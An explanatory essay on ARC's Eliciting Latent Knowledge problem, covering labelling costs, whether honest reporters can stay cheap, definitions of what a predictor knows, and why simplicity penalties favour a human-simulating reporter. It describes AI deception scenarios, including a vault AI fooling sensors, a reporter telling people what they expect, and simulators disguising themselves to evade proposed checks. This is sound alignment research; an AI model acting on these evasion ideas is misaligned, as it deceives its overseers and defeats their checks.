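### Paying for the labels once

A developer might instead run the compute-intensive procedure on a small training set and use the labels to train a reporter that takes little compute to run. One reader of ARC's contest announcement defended a similar proposal, pointing out that users do not have to repeat the work of creating the data.

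Whether this fits the budget depends on how much of the cost is for preparing the procedure and how much is for each label. Excluding the cost of training the reporter, the overhead is (F + nc) / T, where F is the cost of preparing the procedure, n is the number of labels, c is the cost of each label and T is the cost of training the predictor. The table assumes a predictor that costs $1 billion to train and a reporter that needs 10,000 labels.

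| Labelling procedure | Preparation | Cost per label | Total | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful work by experts | None | $1,000 | $10 million | 1% |
| A very long calculation for each question | None | $1 million | $10 billion | 1,000% |
| Assistants that cost five times as much to train as the predictor | $5 billion | $1,000 | $5.01 billion | 501% |

A developer can easily afford to pay experts $1,000 per label. It could also afford the long calculations if the reporter could learn from ten labels, since the overhead would fall to 1%. But most of the cost of AI-assisted science comes from training assistants good enough to teach people what the predictor knows. The developer has to pay this before getting the first label, so needing fewer labels barely helps. The same is true of a long study of the network.

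The work of preparation could be spread across several generations of predictors if the lessons from one applied to the next. People would certainly keep any physics they learned. But one reason to train a larger predictor is that it learns things its predecessor did not, and the old lessons don't cover those things.

Even if every label is correct, training can still produce a reporter that simulates the better-informed people who labelled the data. This does no harm if those people know everything the predictor knows and the reporter reasons well enough. If they know less than the predictor, the reporter shares their blind spots, and nothing in the training set reveals this. One-off labelling is therefore a good solution when each question takes many resources to answer, but a poor one when the knowledge itself takes many resources to acquire.

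### Would an unlimited budget be enough?

ARC's counterexample to AI-assisted science depends on the cost limit. When a reader of the contest announcement asked whether the method could solve ELK without that limit, ARC replied that it would probably still fail, or at least need a lot more work. People would still have only a finite amount of training data and no clear scheme for collecting it. They might never work out all the science, however long they had. The model might also develop goal-directed processes of its own that outpaced the people overseeing it.

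Another reader asked for an example of a strategy that failed only because it required too much computation. ARC's only example was making the predictor as ignorant as people are. It did not know how to solve the problem for superhuman systems even with a very large amount of computation, and thought that finding such a method would probably be most of the way to a full solution. ARC does expect that people could eventually understand the facts missing in its test cases, but this is weaker than having a procedure guaranteed to work for every predictor.

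Friedl and colleagues formalize the question with causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with additional nodes for an agent's decisions and for its utility, the quantity that training rewards. In their main example, an AI sees measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers questions about the weather. Its answer is the decision D. Sunshine, Y, affects the measurements, but neither the AI nor its developers observe it. The diagram has no arrow from Y to the utility, because developers cannot base a reward directly on something they don't observe.

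Changes in the environment alter the probabilities in the diagram. For example, the reports might start coming from a hotter country, or the wind gauge might jam. The model represents an agent as a rule that assigns a policy to every such change. An agent is "robustly capable" if each of these policies maximizes expected utility.

The model also separates the true diagram, M*, from the agent's beliefs, Mᴬ. An answer is truthful if it equals the actual value of Y. It is honest if it is the value that the agent considers most likely:

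D = the value y that maximizes Pr(Y = y | what the agent observes) in Mᴬ

A soccer referee who relies on assistants who are right 99% of the time will sometimes give an honest answer that is false.

Friedl and colleagues also prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide when the agent's observations are enough to determine the true answer and the agent is sufficiently capable. The proof builds on an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt. An agent's regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy. If its regret stays below δ under every change in the environment, the errors in its model's probabilities are at most proportional to δ.

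The true answer has probability 1 given the observations, so the agent assigns it a probability of at least 1 − Cδ, where δ is the agent's regret and C is a constant that depends on the diagram. If Cδ is less than ½, the agent must consider the true answer the most likely one. For instance, if C were 20, a regret below 0.025 would be enough. C grows with the size of the diagram, so a detailed model of the world could require a very capable agent.

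The result holds for almost all diagrams with one decision and one utility, as long as the best policy depends on the state of the environment and the decision does not influence anything else that affects the utility. The second condition is a better fit for an AI that only answers questions than for one that earns its reward by acting on a vault. Where the result applies, developers can encourage honesty by rewarding true answers, if they can tell which answers are true.

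The earlier impossibility result covers evaluators who make mistakes only outside training, such as an engineer who labels code correctly in training but would miss subtle bugs in code designed to fool people. The proof compares two goals, giving the answer most likely to be true and giving the answer the engineer would give. The same policies are best for both goals in training, but not on the deceptive code, so a training strategy with no preference between equally capable agents may produce one that aims to give the engineer's answer.

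Neither result depends on computation. Friedl and colleagues note that an AI might know more than people because it has more computing power to draw inferences, but they set this aside and assume that every agent makes the best possible use of its model. Their definition of a solution doesn't limit training cost or running time, so the impossibility result applies even to a developer with unlimited money and is not evidence for or against ARC's cost limit.

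Within this model, money could still help by extending training to more situations or by making the evaluator more reliable. If the evaluator were never wrong in any situation, giving its answer would be the same as telling the truth, and the two goals would no longer conflict. AI-assisted science aims to produce such an evaluator, but ARC doubts that people could ever become one. The theorems cannot settle the question because they leave out ontology mismatch. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that such a mismatch may make it hard even to define an honest answer, since a question could refer to something that has no counterpart in the AI's model.

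## Whether an honest reporter can always be cheap

A developer can stay within the compute limit only if the direct translator takes little computation to run. If finding the diamond in the predictor's internal state took more computation than forecasting the video, better training methods would not help, because every honest answer would exceed the limit. Abram Demski raised this possibility in *ELK Computational Complexity: Three Levels of Difficulty* (2022), and Christiano replied in the comments.

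Demski starts from ARC's worst-case standard. ARC wants a method to work even when the predictor's correct translation is arbitrarily complex. Taken literally, this makes ELK intractable, because for any budget, some predictor would need a translator that exceeds it. Researchers could at best hope for a good approximation.

Demski adds that a working method for finding an honest reporter would usually settle whether the reporter can answer in a reasonable time. The search has to run candidate reporters to see how they answer, so a proof that it finishes in a reasonable time is nearly a proof that the reporter it finds answers in a reasonable time, at least on the training questions. Nobody has such a method, so Demski looks directly for a limit on how much computation the translator needs.

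One reader suggested relaxing the standard instead, so that any procedure that would eventually give the answer counts as a solution, however slow. For ELK, this would mean counting brute-force translation as a solution again. Computer scientists do use the looser standard when they talk about exact inference in Bayes nets, where their algorithms can take impossibly long.

### Three definitions of knowledge

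How much computation an honest reporter needs depends on how much it has to report. Demski ranks three definitions of what a predictor knows by how hard they are for a reporter to satisfy, with level 3 the hardest.

At level 3, the predictor knows everything that one could infer from its activity. If it knows how someone has set up a row of dominoes, the reporter has to know how they will fall, even if the predictor never worked that out. Demski had described this kind of translation in an earlier essay, *ELK Thought Dump*. It uses a probability distribution P that covers both the outside world and the predictor's own computation:

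answer to X = P(X | complete record of the predictor's computation)

This gives "correct translation" a clear meaning, but constructing P requires already having solved the translation problem, because P has to cover worlds described in concepts that people do not use and assign probabilities to human statements in those worlds. Perfect inference would also work out consequences that the predictor never considered. Demski regards these extra answers as harmless for safety, since the danger lies in facts that the predictor knows and people don't. They indicate that level 3 is stricter than ELK requires.

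The essay also considers setting P to the distribution the human would have with unlimited time to think. Demski argues that people could never rationally prefer another reporter to this one, because any reasons they would find for trusting the other after enough thought would already have shaped this one's answers. Like the slow procedures that ARC hopes to use as definitions, this procedure specifies an answer that would take too much computation for anyone to find.

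Level 2 counts only knowledge that is computationally accessible. Demski imagines a book that explains SuperSort, a fictional sorting method faster than any real one. Someone who owns the book knows how to write SuperSort in a practical sense, because they can look it up, but someone who owns only an encrypted copy and has no key does not, even though that copy contains the same information.

To make this precise, Demski defines L-knowledge. A program reads the record of the predictor's computation and gives two outputs. One says whether the program can answer the question in this situation, and the other gives the answer. The predictor has L-knowledge of the answer if some program that claims to be able to answer satisfies

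K + log T < L

where K is the program's length and T is its running time. With lengths in bits and logarithms to base 2, a 1,000-bit program that takes a million steps scores about 1,020. The program must be right in every situation in which it claims to have an answer. Without that rule, the definition would be trivial, because one of two tiny programs, "always say yes" and "always say no", is right about any single case.

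Under this rule, a translation that is right 95% of the time does not establish L-knowledge, so Demski worries that a predictor might know something in a meaningful sense without having L-knowledge of it. This matters most if a vault AI uses such a fact against its owner, for instance by exploiting an undetectable flaw to launch itself and the diamond into space while every sensor reads normal. Demski conjectures that if an AI's plans depend on a fact, meaning it would act differently if the fact were different, then it has L-knowledge of that fact for some fairly low L. If so, a reporter that revealed all such L-knowledge would expose the plan.

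Even then, the translator would take little compute to run, but finding it might take an impossibly long search. Level 1 is an attempt to limit the search too. At this level the predictor must also know what it knows. Demski imagines someone who believes that water consists of tiny demons but whose every prediction matches ordinary chemistry. A slightly different version of this person could give the chemist's answers, so by level 2's standard the person arguably knows the chemistry without being aware of it. Demski reasons that a deceiver must be aware that it could tell the truth, so a method that worked only at level 1 might still eliminate deception.

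Demski has no formal definition of level 1, and level 1 would leave out much of what ARC worries about. A human simulator can answer wrongly without intending to deceive. If the predictor forecasts the effects of a tampered camera without representing that it is doing so, the reporter can meet level 1 without mentioning the tampering, and the owner still loses the diamond.

### Large, but small next to the predictor

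Christiano replied that Demski had conflated two claims. ARC holds that the computation a direct translator needs can grow without limit, but not that it can grow without limit relative to the predictor's. The translator might, for example, always need 0.1% as much computation as the predictor. A predictor that needs 10 trillion operations for a forecast would then need a translator that uses 10 billion, and a predictor a thousand times larger would need one that uses 10 trillion. Demski answered that he had assumed all along that ARC meant complexity relative to the predictor, and asked why Christiano thought that relative complexity had a limit.

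Christiano's reason is that ARC says a model "knows" the value of X only when it behaves differently depending on X and thereby achieves a lower loss. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues explain that when they judge a counterexample, they check whether some feature of the AI's computation reliably tracks the fact in question and whether this tracking is what lowers the loss. They consider these informal signs of knowledge and do not expect a formal definition until someone has solved the problem.

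Christiano thinks this covers fewer facts than level 2, because a fact that a program could extract from the predictor counts only if the predictor uses it. It also differs from level 1, since a predictor can use an estimate of X without being aware that it does.

If only used facts count, a limit on the translator's cost becomes plausible. Suppose the predictor's forecast depends on whether the diamond is in the thief's bag. Then some step in its computation must produce a result that varies with the diamond's location and feeds into the forecast. A reporter could at worst repeat the computation up to that step and then express the result in human terms. Christiano's conjectured bound has this form:

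cost of reporter ≤ cost of the part of the predictor that uses the knowledge + h

where h depends only on the complexity of the human's model. Christiano presents this as a hope and has no proof of it.

The bound would be useful, but it is weaker than the 0.1% illustration. Let C be the cost of running the predictor and u the share of that cost that goes into the part using the knowledge. Dividing by C gives

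reporter's cost as a share of the predictor's ≤ u + h/C

Because h is a fixed overhead, h/C shrinks as the predictor grows, but nothing in the argument makes u small. If u were 1, the bound would allow a reporter that takes as much compute to run as the predictor, doubling the total. Such a reporter would use far less compute than any brute-force method, but it would not meet ARC's requirement that running times stay similar. To meet that requirement, the reporter has to reuse the predictor's results instead of recomputing them, or need only a small part of them.

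The bound also has a weak point in the last step, where the reporter expresses a result in human terms. Christiano's formula makes the computation for this step depend only on the human's model, but the difficulty of translation also depends on how the predictor represents the result. If the predictor stores the diamond's location in a scrambled form that is convenient for forecasting, unscrambling it might take much more computation than either the human's model or the forecast. Demski's conjecture about plans has the same gap, since it too assumes that a short, fast program can read whatever an AI uses.

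Christiano and colleagues accept that a translation can be more complex than the predictor if complexity means the number of bits needed to describe it. A few physical laws can describe a predictor with an enormous number of nodes, while the patterns that make up a diamond or a person might take far more bits to describe. This is compatible with the bound if the bound concerns running time, because a predictor with a short description can still take very long to run. They say, however, that a reporter much less complex than its predictor seems to be the typical case.

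Keeping the reporter's compute low is harder when the predictor learns while it runs. A predictor might identify what kinds of objects are in the vault and train a small model to simulate them faster. That inner model would have knowledge in a form that depends on the video, so the reporter would have to solve a small ELK problem before it could answer. Christiano and colleagues point out that the predictor already solves a learning problem for every video, so its compute rises along with the reporter's. If training a reporter adds 1% to the compute needed to train a model, training an inner reporter adds about 1% to the compute needed to train the inner model. This works only if there is already a solution for the outer model that needs little extra compute, and the inner training process can be made to use it.

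### Does the bound cover the questions people want to ask?

A later post on the Alignment Forum, written for the research training program SERI MATS, argues that Christiano's bound holds only for a narrow version of ELK. The post interprets the bound to mean that a reporter needs at most enough computation to recreate the predictor, plus a fixed amount for talking to people. This would be enough to report facts that the predictor represents explicitly, but people will ask about other things too. A predictor might represent where the diamond and the vault's walls are without representing whether the diamond is inside the vault. The reporter would have to work that out, and for other questions the additional computation could be arbitrarily large.

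The example is less convincing than the general point. Comparing a location with some walls is easy, and h already covers this comparison because the reasoning uses only the human's concept of "inside". But people can also ask short questions that take a very long time to answer, and understanding such a question does not make the answer feasible to compute. Christiano's bound holds for these questions only if the predictor doesn't count as knowing the answers.

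The post also objects to ARC's definition of knowledge. Once the predictor has concluded that a screen covers the lens, nothing behind the screen affects what the camera will show. Knowing where the diamond is would not lower the predictor's loss, so by ARC's definition the predictor doesn't know where it is, and the reporter may give any answer. Yet this seems to be the kind of case ARC invented ELK to handle.

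The objection shows that a reporter may be unable to say whether the diamond is still there, but not that it would fail to reveal the danger. If nothing behind the screen could ever affect the footage, training would not reward the predictor for tracking the diamond, and there might be no knowledge to elicit. In practice, a screen sometimes slips later in the video, so a predictor that tracks what is behind it will often forecast better. Even a predictor that has stopped tracking the diamond still uses the fact that the picture comes from a screen. Christiano and colleagues say that they mainly want to distinguish the normal explanation for a reassuring picture, such as an undisturbed diamond in front of a working camera, from every abnormal one. They do not need the details of the abnormal explanation, so an honest answer to "Is the camera filming the room?" would be enough to reject the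 plan.

The post proposes setting an upper limit on program length and running time for each question separately. The method repeatedly breaks a question into simpler ones until they can be answered directly from the predictor's stored information. Adding up the lengths and running times of all the programs involved gives the limit for the original question. The same can be done for any finite list of questions, and an owner who cares about one diamond may need only a short list. No single limit covers every question a person could ask, because there is always a harder one.

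This shows that answering takes a finite amount of computation, which is a much weaker result than ARC needs. The limit for a single question could still be a trillion times the computation the predictor uses. The post mentions factoring a very large number as a task that a person could describe in full and never finish.

### The factors of a large number

Multiplying 101 by 103 to get 10,403 is easy. Recovering the two factors from 10,403 takes longer, because it requires trying possible divisors until one works. Multiplying two primes of 1,024 binary digits each still takes a tiny fraction of a second. Factoring their product, which has 2,048 binary digits, would take roughly 2¹¹⁷ steps with the number field sieve, a standard method for ordinary computers, or about five billion years at a billion billion steps per second.

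Suppose such a number is printed on the vault door, and someone asks the reporter for its smaller prime factor. The predictor stores the number because it has to forecast how the number will look on camera. Each number has only one set of prime factors, so the predictor's internal state determines the answer.

At level 3, the predictor counts as knowing the factor, because the correct factor has probability 1 given the number, and perfect inference would find it. An honest reporter would have to compute for billions of years to report the factor, though the predictor stored the number with almost no computation. If ELK required this, no bound on the reporter's computation relative to the predictor's could hold.

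The definition of honesty used by Friedl and colleagues gives the same result, because they assume that every agent makes perfect use of its model. If the two primes determine the number on the label in that model, then once the AI has read the label, it assigns probability 1 to the correct factor. This assumption makes the theorems possible, but here it means that the AI counts as already believing the answer to a calculation it cannot do.

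Demski's example of the encrypted book suggests that at level 2 the predictor does not know the factor, because the information is present but unusable. The formula K + log T < L gives a different result. A short program that tries every possible divisor might take about 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, but the logarithm reduces this to about 1,024 bits. The predictor therefore has L-knowledge of the factor once L is slightly more than 1,024 bits plus the program's length. The formula even gives this infeasible program a lower total than the number field sieve if the sieve's code is more than about 900 bits longer, although the sieve is faster by a factor of around 2⁹⁰⁰.

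Choosing a small L doesn't avoid this, because L must also be large enough to allow real translators. A neural network with a million parameters takes millions of bits to describe, and any L that allows it also allows a program that tries every divisor. So L-knowledge can keep an honest reporter within ARC's budget only if we add a separate limit on running time. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines information with such a limit. It fixes the time available to an observer, then looks for the shortest combined description of a model and the data that the observer could use within that time. The factors are effectively random digits to someone who has the number on the label but far too little time to factor it, while they contain nothing new for someone with enough time. This kind of definition gives the answer Demski intended, but it still doesn't establish whether the predictor uses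 the information.

Level 1 also excludes the factor. The predictor may be aware that the number has two prime factors, but it can't be aware of what they are because it has no usable knowledge of them.

The natural answer by ARC's standard is that the predictor doesn't know the factors, because it uses only their product. But the informal test is to ask what would happen if the fact were different, and different factors would have changed the number on the label and therefore the forecast. In this sense the predictor's behavior does depend on the factors. To exclude them, one has to say that the forecast depends on them only through their product, and that the predictor never computes anything that would distinguish "knowing the factors" from "knowing the product". This is sensible, but it makes Christiano's bound depend heavily on how we define what a predictor uses. If a predictor counted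 as using every fact that influences what it sees, the label would refute the bound.

An honest answer takes little compute, however, if the predictor's observations include the manufacturer choosing the two primes, and it must later predict a keypad's display as a thief types one of them in. The predictor then stores that prime and uses it to lower its loss, so a reporter can look it up.

| Definition of knowledge | The predictor has only the product | The predictor uses the factors to forecast the keypad |
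|---|---|---|
| Level 3: anything that follows from its state | Knows the factors | Knows the factors |
| Friedl and colleagues: whatever its model makes most likely | Knows the factors | Knows the factors |
| Level 2, as the encrypted book suggests | Does not | Knows the factors |
| Level 2, by the formula | Knows the factors once L is a little over 1,024 plus the length of a short program | Knows the factors, usually at a much lower L |
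| Level 1: knows that it knows | Does not | Only if it is aware of having them |
| ARC: information used to lower the loss | Does not, on the natural reading | Knows the factors |

ARC loses little by excusing the reporter in the first case, because a predictor that cannot compute the factors cannot foresee a plan that depends on them, and so has no hidden knowledge of the plan to report. The problem would be serious if a predictor clearly used a fact about the diamond but stored it in a form as hard to decode as the factors are to find. Neither Demski nor the later post constructs such a predictor. Christiano told Demski that he knew of no case that seemed impossible, and that arguments for impossibility often rely on cases in which it is unclear whether the model knows the answer. If someone found a clear impossible case, he would want to revise the problem statement openly instead of quietly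 restricting it to solvable cases.

So an honest reporter may still need a lot of computation in some cases. The most that anyone has shown is that the obvious examples depend on a generous definition of knowledge. Even if Christiano's bound is true, training might select a human simulator that needs even less computation.

### ARC's odds

Without a proof, ARC's researchers have given estimates. In their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues say their views differ, but Christiano gives perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution is possible and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change their picture of the problem. They were optimistic partly because their first impression had been wrong. They had thought the core difficulty was finding any loss function that preferred the direct translator, but several of their ideas now seemed to handle the simplest version of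 that problem.

ARC then ran its contest for solutions in early 2022. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, although most entries explored approaches its researchers had already considered. In the comments on the results, one of those researchers put the chance of solving the whole problem in the worst case at maybe one in three. After about nine months of work, the team had mostly ruled out a simple trick but had not found anything like a fundamental obstruction. The one-in-three estimate is hard to compare with Christiano's earlier 50%, because his was the chance that a solution exists, while the later one seems closer to the chance of finding it.

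More recent odds are lower, but they concern a different program. *ARC's research agenda* relays an account by David Matolcsi, who worked on ARC's theory team from late 2023 to early 2025. He says ARC's researchers usually give the ambitious version of their later agenda a 10–20% chance of success, while he puts the chance that the full plan works close to zero. That agenda depends on finding efficient explanations of how a network behaves, and could fail even if every direct translator required little computation.

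## Why preferring the simplest reporter fails

The most familiar way to break the tie between the two reporters is to prefer the simpler one, so Christiano and colleagues begin by penalizing complexity, the amount of information needed to specify a reporter.

### The case for a simplicity penalty

A human simulator contains a full copy of the human's Bayes net, a procedure for doing inference in it, and a way of getting the video out of the predictor. The direct translator only has to specify where in the predictor to find each human concept, so it can leave out the human's beliefs about how one thing affects another.

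Suppose the human's net has 10,000 yes-or-no nodes with ten parents each. Each node's table needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 probabilities, one for every combination of its parents' values, so the simulator has to store about 10 million numbers. If the translator can determine each node's value by checking whether most of 100 particular predictor nodes are on, it has to store only 10,000 × 100 = 1 million references.

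The gap widens if the reporter answers a single question, such as whether the diamond is in the vault. The translator may then need only 100 references. The simulator saves little by specializing, because a person judging that question might draw on almost anything else they believe. Christiano and colleagues point out that developers could use a single-question reporter as a check, by training a general reporter that has to agree with it.

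In the formula for the total loss, the penalty is now description length, with λ as its weight:

total loss = loss on the answers + λ × description length

The description length of a neural network is hard to measure, so ARC's sample code uses the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters instead, with λ set to 0.1. This is a version of weight decay, a routine technique in machine learning. Early stopping, which ends training before the network learns anything very intricate, can have a similar effect. ARC thinks one counterexample defeats essentially all such methods, so it doesn't choose between them.

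Many people have the intuition that honesty is simple. Christiano writes in *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* that a large fraction of the optimists he has met in machine learning expect to find a way to get smart enough models to report their beliefs honestly. In a summary below the essay, a reader explains that "answer as well as you can" feels like a much simpler way to get questions right than predicting what a person would say.

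### How the translator outgrows the simulator

The simulator's length depends on the human's net, which stays the same when a developer trains a larger predictor. The translator's length also depends on the predictor. If each human concept depends on 10,000 predictor nodes instead of 100, the translator needs 100 million references, ten times as many numbers as the simulator stores.

ARC illustrates this with a reporter that counts the people in a room. If the predictor models the room as rigid bodies, a person is a modest number of parts that move together. If it models the room as molecules, atoms or fields, each extra layer between its model and ours can make the definition of "person" longer. Restricting the reporter to one kind of question doesn't prevent this, since this reporter only counts people. Christiano and colleagues admit that the example is not very realistic and that the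 definition cannot keep getting longer forever, because the physical world has finite complexity. They think other mismatches between the predictor's model and ours could have the same effect, and they find it plausible that translation is already complicated for existing networks.

Christiano had made a similar argument in *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, using the map c from the AI's picture of the world to the human's. Only the honest formula contains c. When he compares it with the simulator's formula, most of their complexity cancels out, leaving the complexity of c to be compared with that of the human's model of the world. He suspects that the human's model is shorter. People may have arrived at it by looking for simple models that predict well, and a simplicity penalty is almost ideally suited to finding such a model. There is no similar reason for c to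 be short. But he calls the argument "kind of shaky", leaves open that c might be simple, and recommends working through specific examples.

### Affordable but not cheapest

An example with invented round numbers shows what the argument implies for the cost limit. Suppose the human simulator takes 10⁹ units to specify, regardless of the predictor, and the translator takes 0.1% as many units as the predictor, the ratio in Christiano's earlier illustration. Suppose also that each unit takes one operation to run, which connects length with the cost limit.

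| Predictor | Direct translator | Translator as a share of the predictor | Human simulator | Shorter reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 10⁷ | 0.1% | 10⁹ | Translator |
| 10¹¹ | 10⁸ | 0.1% | 10⁹ | Translator |
| 10¹² | 10⁹ | 0.1% | 10⁹ | Neither |
| 10¹³ | 10¹⁰ | 0.1% | 10⁹ | Simulator |
| 10¹⁴ | 10¹¹ | 0.1% | 10⁹ | Simulator |

The crossover is where 0.001 × N = 10⁹, so N, the size of the predictor, is 10¹².

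The translator for the predictor with 10¹³ units has 10¹⁰ units, so it adds only 0.1% to the computation needed to run the predictor, which few developers would mind. But the translator is ten times as long as the simulator. The two do equally well on the training answers, so the simulator's total loss is lower by λ × 9 billion. A smaller λ narrows this difference but doesn't reverse it. A negative λ, which would reward length, would not help either, because a simulator can be padded with any amount of useless code.

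A translator can therefore stay within the computational limit without being the reporter that a simplicity penalty favors. The limit compares the translator with the predictor, while the penalty compares it with the simulator. A larger predictor raises the limit for the translator but leaves the simulator unchanged. Even a proof that honest reporters always stay within the limit would not show that a simplicity penalty selects them.

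Experiments on small models could also be misleading. At 10¹⁰ units, the translator is a hundred times shorter than the competing reporter, and the penalty works well. A researcher who saw only that result would have no reason to expect the translator to become the longer of the two at the somewhat larger sizes in the table.

The crossover point depends on these numbers. If a translator for one narrow question needed a thousandth as many units, it would be shorter than the simulator until the predictor reached 10¹⁵. If translators stopped growing at 10⁸ units, perhaps because large predictors share most of our concepts, the simulator would never be shorter. The counterexample requires the translator to keep growing until it is longer than the simulator. ARC argues only that the translator's size has no obvious upper bound, which is enough under its worst-case standard.

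A simulator that is much shorter than the translator can also include extra code to disguise itself, and ARC used such disguises against several entries in its contest. ARC's *ELK prize results* explains that some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same. But the simulator could use that state as a random seed to pick one of the possible worlds that fit the video, so its answers would vary without being any more accurate. Others proposed penalizing a reporter if another model could use it to predict human behavior. A simulator could avoid this penalty by scrambling its own code so that the human model inside it is too hard to extract. Both disguises make the simulator longer, but if it starts out 9 billion units shorter than the translator, it can add them and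 still be shorter.

### The Game of Life

"Person" and "diamond" are vague terms, so Christiano and colleagues repeat the argument in John Conway's Game of Life, a world where everything is exact. The world is a grid of cells, each either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbors survives, and a dead cell with exactly three live neighbors comes to life. All other cells die or stay dead.

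In ARC's example, the predictor has learned these rules. It starts with a probability for every possible history of the grid, discards the histories that conflict with the sensor data, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. It then uses these probabilities to forecast the next observations.

The people in this example see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they explain these counts using seven types of object.

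| Object | Live cells | Behavior | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Varies | Grows and shrinks randomly | Forms when two objects collide |
| Stable | Varies | Stays still | Active turns into it on 10% of steps |
| A | 4 | Stays still | Active decays into it on 5% of steps |
| B | 3 | Moves back and forth | Active decays into it on 3% of steps |
| C | 6 to 8 | Flickers between these sizes | Active decays into it on 1% of steps |
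| D | 5 | Moves diagonally at speed 1 | Active emits one on 2% of steps |
| E | 13 | Moves horizontally or vertically at speed 2 | Active emits one on 0.1% of steps |

"Active" and "Stable" are catch-all terms for things people find confusing. The lettered objects correspond to exact patterns of cells. D, for example, is the five-cell pattern that Game of Life enthusiasts call a glider. People can answer useful questions without knowing this. If there is a D at (4, 10) at step 30, they can say it will be at (5, 11) at step 34.

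Suppose every question asks for the probability that object X is at location L at time T. Let P(h) be the probability that the predictor gives to cell history h after inference, and let P_H be the human's probability. The two reporters compute:

direct translator: the sum of P(h) over the histories in which X's cell pattern is at L at time T

human simulator: the sum over all histories of P(h) × P_H(X is at L at time T, given the counts in h)

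The direct translator and the human simulator disagree when one pattern produces the cell counts that people expect from another. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, an earlier version of the example, describes people sending a glider through an area to find out whether it contains any cells. Thick walls of unchanging cells protect the glider. An adversary turns part of a wall into "soup", a churning mass of cells that regulates its own cell count to look like solid wall. The adversary can then get through and divert the glider. The direct translator reports the soup, while the human simulator reports that the wall is intact because the count hasn't changed.

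To compare the lengths of the two reporters, ARC assumes that it takes little code to check a location for a pattern, extract the counts, or look up an object in a human's version of events. The translator's length then comes mainly from the cell patterns, and the simulator's from the rules in the table. If E were a pattern of a million cells, the translator would have to record every cell, but the human's rule would still be that E moves horizontally or vertically at a certain speed. The translator's length therefore grows linearly with the size of the pattern. ARC says that the rules grow sublinearly, but doesn't give a formula. If, for example, a pattern of n cells took n units to store and its rules took 1,000 × √n units, the two lengths would be equal at a million cells. At 100 million cells, the translator would be ten times as long as the simulator.

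Comparing running times gives a similar result. To find an object, the translator must compare every cell of the pattern with the grid, which takes time proportional to the number of cells. The simulator mainly checks which object histories fit the counts. ARC assumes that people's observations become coarser as objects get larger, so the time this takes grows more slowly than the number of cells. For large enough objects, the translator is therefore slower than the simulator as well as longer, though in other cases it may save time by reusing inference that the predictor has already done.

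Checking a known location for a pattern can be well within the cost limit. If the predictor updates 1,000 blocks of a million cells each, one step of one history takes a billion updates. Checking the location for a million-cell pattern takes a million comparisons, or 0.1% as many operations.

How convincing the example is depends on two assumptions. The length calculation assumes that listing a pattern's cells is the shortest way to describe it, but a large pattern made of repeated parts could have a much shorter description. The time calculation assumes that extracting the live-cell counts takes little computation. Adding up the live cells in a block of a million takes about as long as comparing them with a stored pattern, so the simulator is faster only if it doesn't have to do the addition itself. That assumption is reasonable because the predictor has to work out the counts anyway to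 make its forecast.

The simulator's inference is a bigger worry. ARC's version of the procedure goes through every possible history of the human's objects, and there could be an astronomical number of these. The objects might have to be absurdly large before the translator became the slower reporter. ARC concludes only that this is possible.

### Reusing the predictor's model of people

The Game of Life example leaves the people and their cameras out of the grid. According to *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, including them would make the problem harder. A real predictor has to forecast what people do, so it already contains a model of how they think. A reporter could use that model instead of specifying its own, and Christiano and colleagues consider this reuse almost inevitable if the reporter and predictor are trained together.

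In *A problem and three ideas*, Christiano imagines an AI whose model of the world takes a trillion bits to specify. Adding a component that answers questions honestly takes another 10,000 bits, while adding one that predicts human answers takes only 1,000. The honest component is longer because it has to spell out how human language relates to the AI's model. The predicting component can rely on the people represented in that model, who already know how to use language, and only has to work out what they would say.

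The complete honest system takes 1,000,000,010,000 bits and the complete dishonest one takes 1,000,000,001,000, a difference of less than one part in 100 million. That difference is negligible by ARC's cost limit. But under a simplicity prior that halves a system's probability for each additional bit, the dishonest system starts out 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ times as probable as the honest one.

Reuse also lowers the crossover in the earlier table. If it shortens the simulator from 10⁹ units to 10⁶, the simulator becomes the shorter reporter once the predictor exceeds 10⁹ units, instead of 10¹².

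Developers might try to prevent reuse by keeping information about people out of the predictor's training data. According to the reader's summary of *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, a follow-up essay concluded that this would be hard in practice. A predictor that knew little about people would also forecast their behavior badly, and the loss in performance could exceed ARC's limit.

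Stopping the reporter from reusing the predictor's model of people would only bring back the original counterexample, in which the reporter learns its own model from the labels. This is why ARC concentrates on that version. A method that handles it will have to rely on something other than simplicity. ARC expects the two kinds of simulator to behave alike in most other respects, so it treats the one that builds its own model as the harder problem.

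A reporter that shared parameters with the predictor might learn from fewer labels, and so tolerate a higher rate of labelling mistakes. But Christiano and colleagues warn that this sharing could favor the human simulator. Without it, the reporter may need a lot of data, all of it very accurate.

### Making the simulator longer

If the translator can't be kept short, developers could try to make the simulator longer. One way is to teach people more, so that the simulator has a larger human model to copy. If developers spend a fixed share of each predictor's budget on AI assistants that do science, the human's model may grow along with the predictor. If the simulator always took 0.2% as many units as the predictor and the translator took 0.1%, the translator would be shorter at every predictor size. But there may be a limit to what people can work out by doing science, however much help they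 have. If the assistants share most of their parameters with the predictor, the simulator may also be able to reuse much of the new knowledge from those parameters instead of specifying it again.

In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, Christiano also considers giving people better observations. The simulator has to reproduce whatever evidence people used to label the data. So if AI helpers built ever more ingenious sensors, describing how those sensors gather evidence might take more information than describing the honest map from the AI's concepts to ours.

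He has doubts about this, partly because people would need to know how the readings from an unfamiliar sensor relate to the world. They would have to ask an AI, which brings back the problem of getting honest answers. Observation also may not be able to keep getting more complex. Even a very smart helper might be limited to building more and smaller cameras, in which case a reporter could assume some upper limit on what people can observe.

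Christiano guesses that the approach will either work completely, because nobody can fool the sensors any longer, or give honesty only a modest, constant advantage. In the earlier example, making the simulator ten times as long would move the crossover from 10¹² to 10¹³ units.

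## Why preferring the fastest reporter fails

Better-informed labellers make a human simulator longer only once, when it copies what they know. Reasoning with that knowledge takes work on every question. ARC's next penalty therefore counts computation time, the number of steps a reporter takes to answer:

total loss = loss on the answers + λ × computation time

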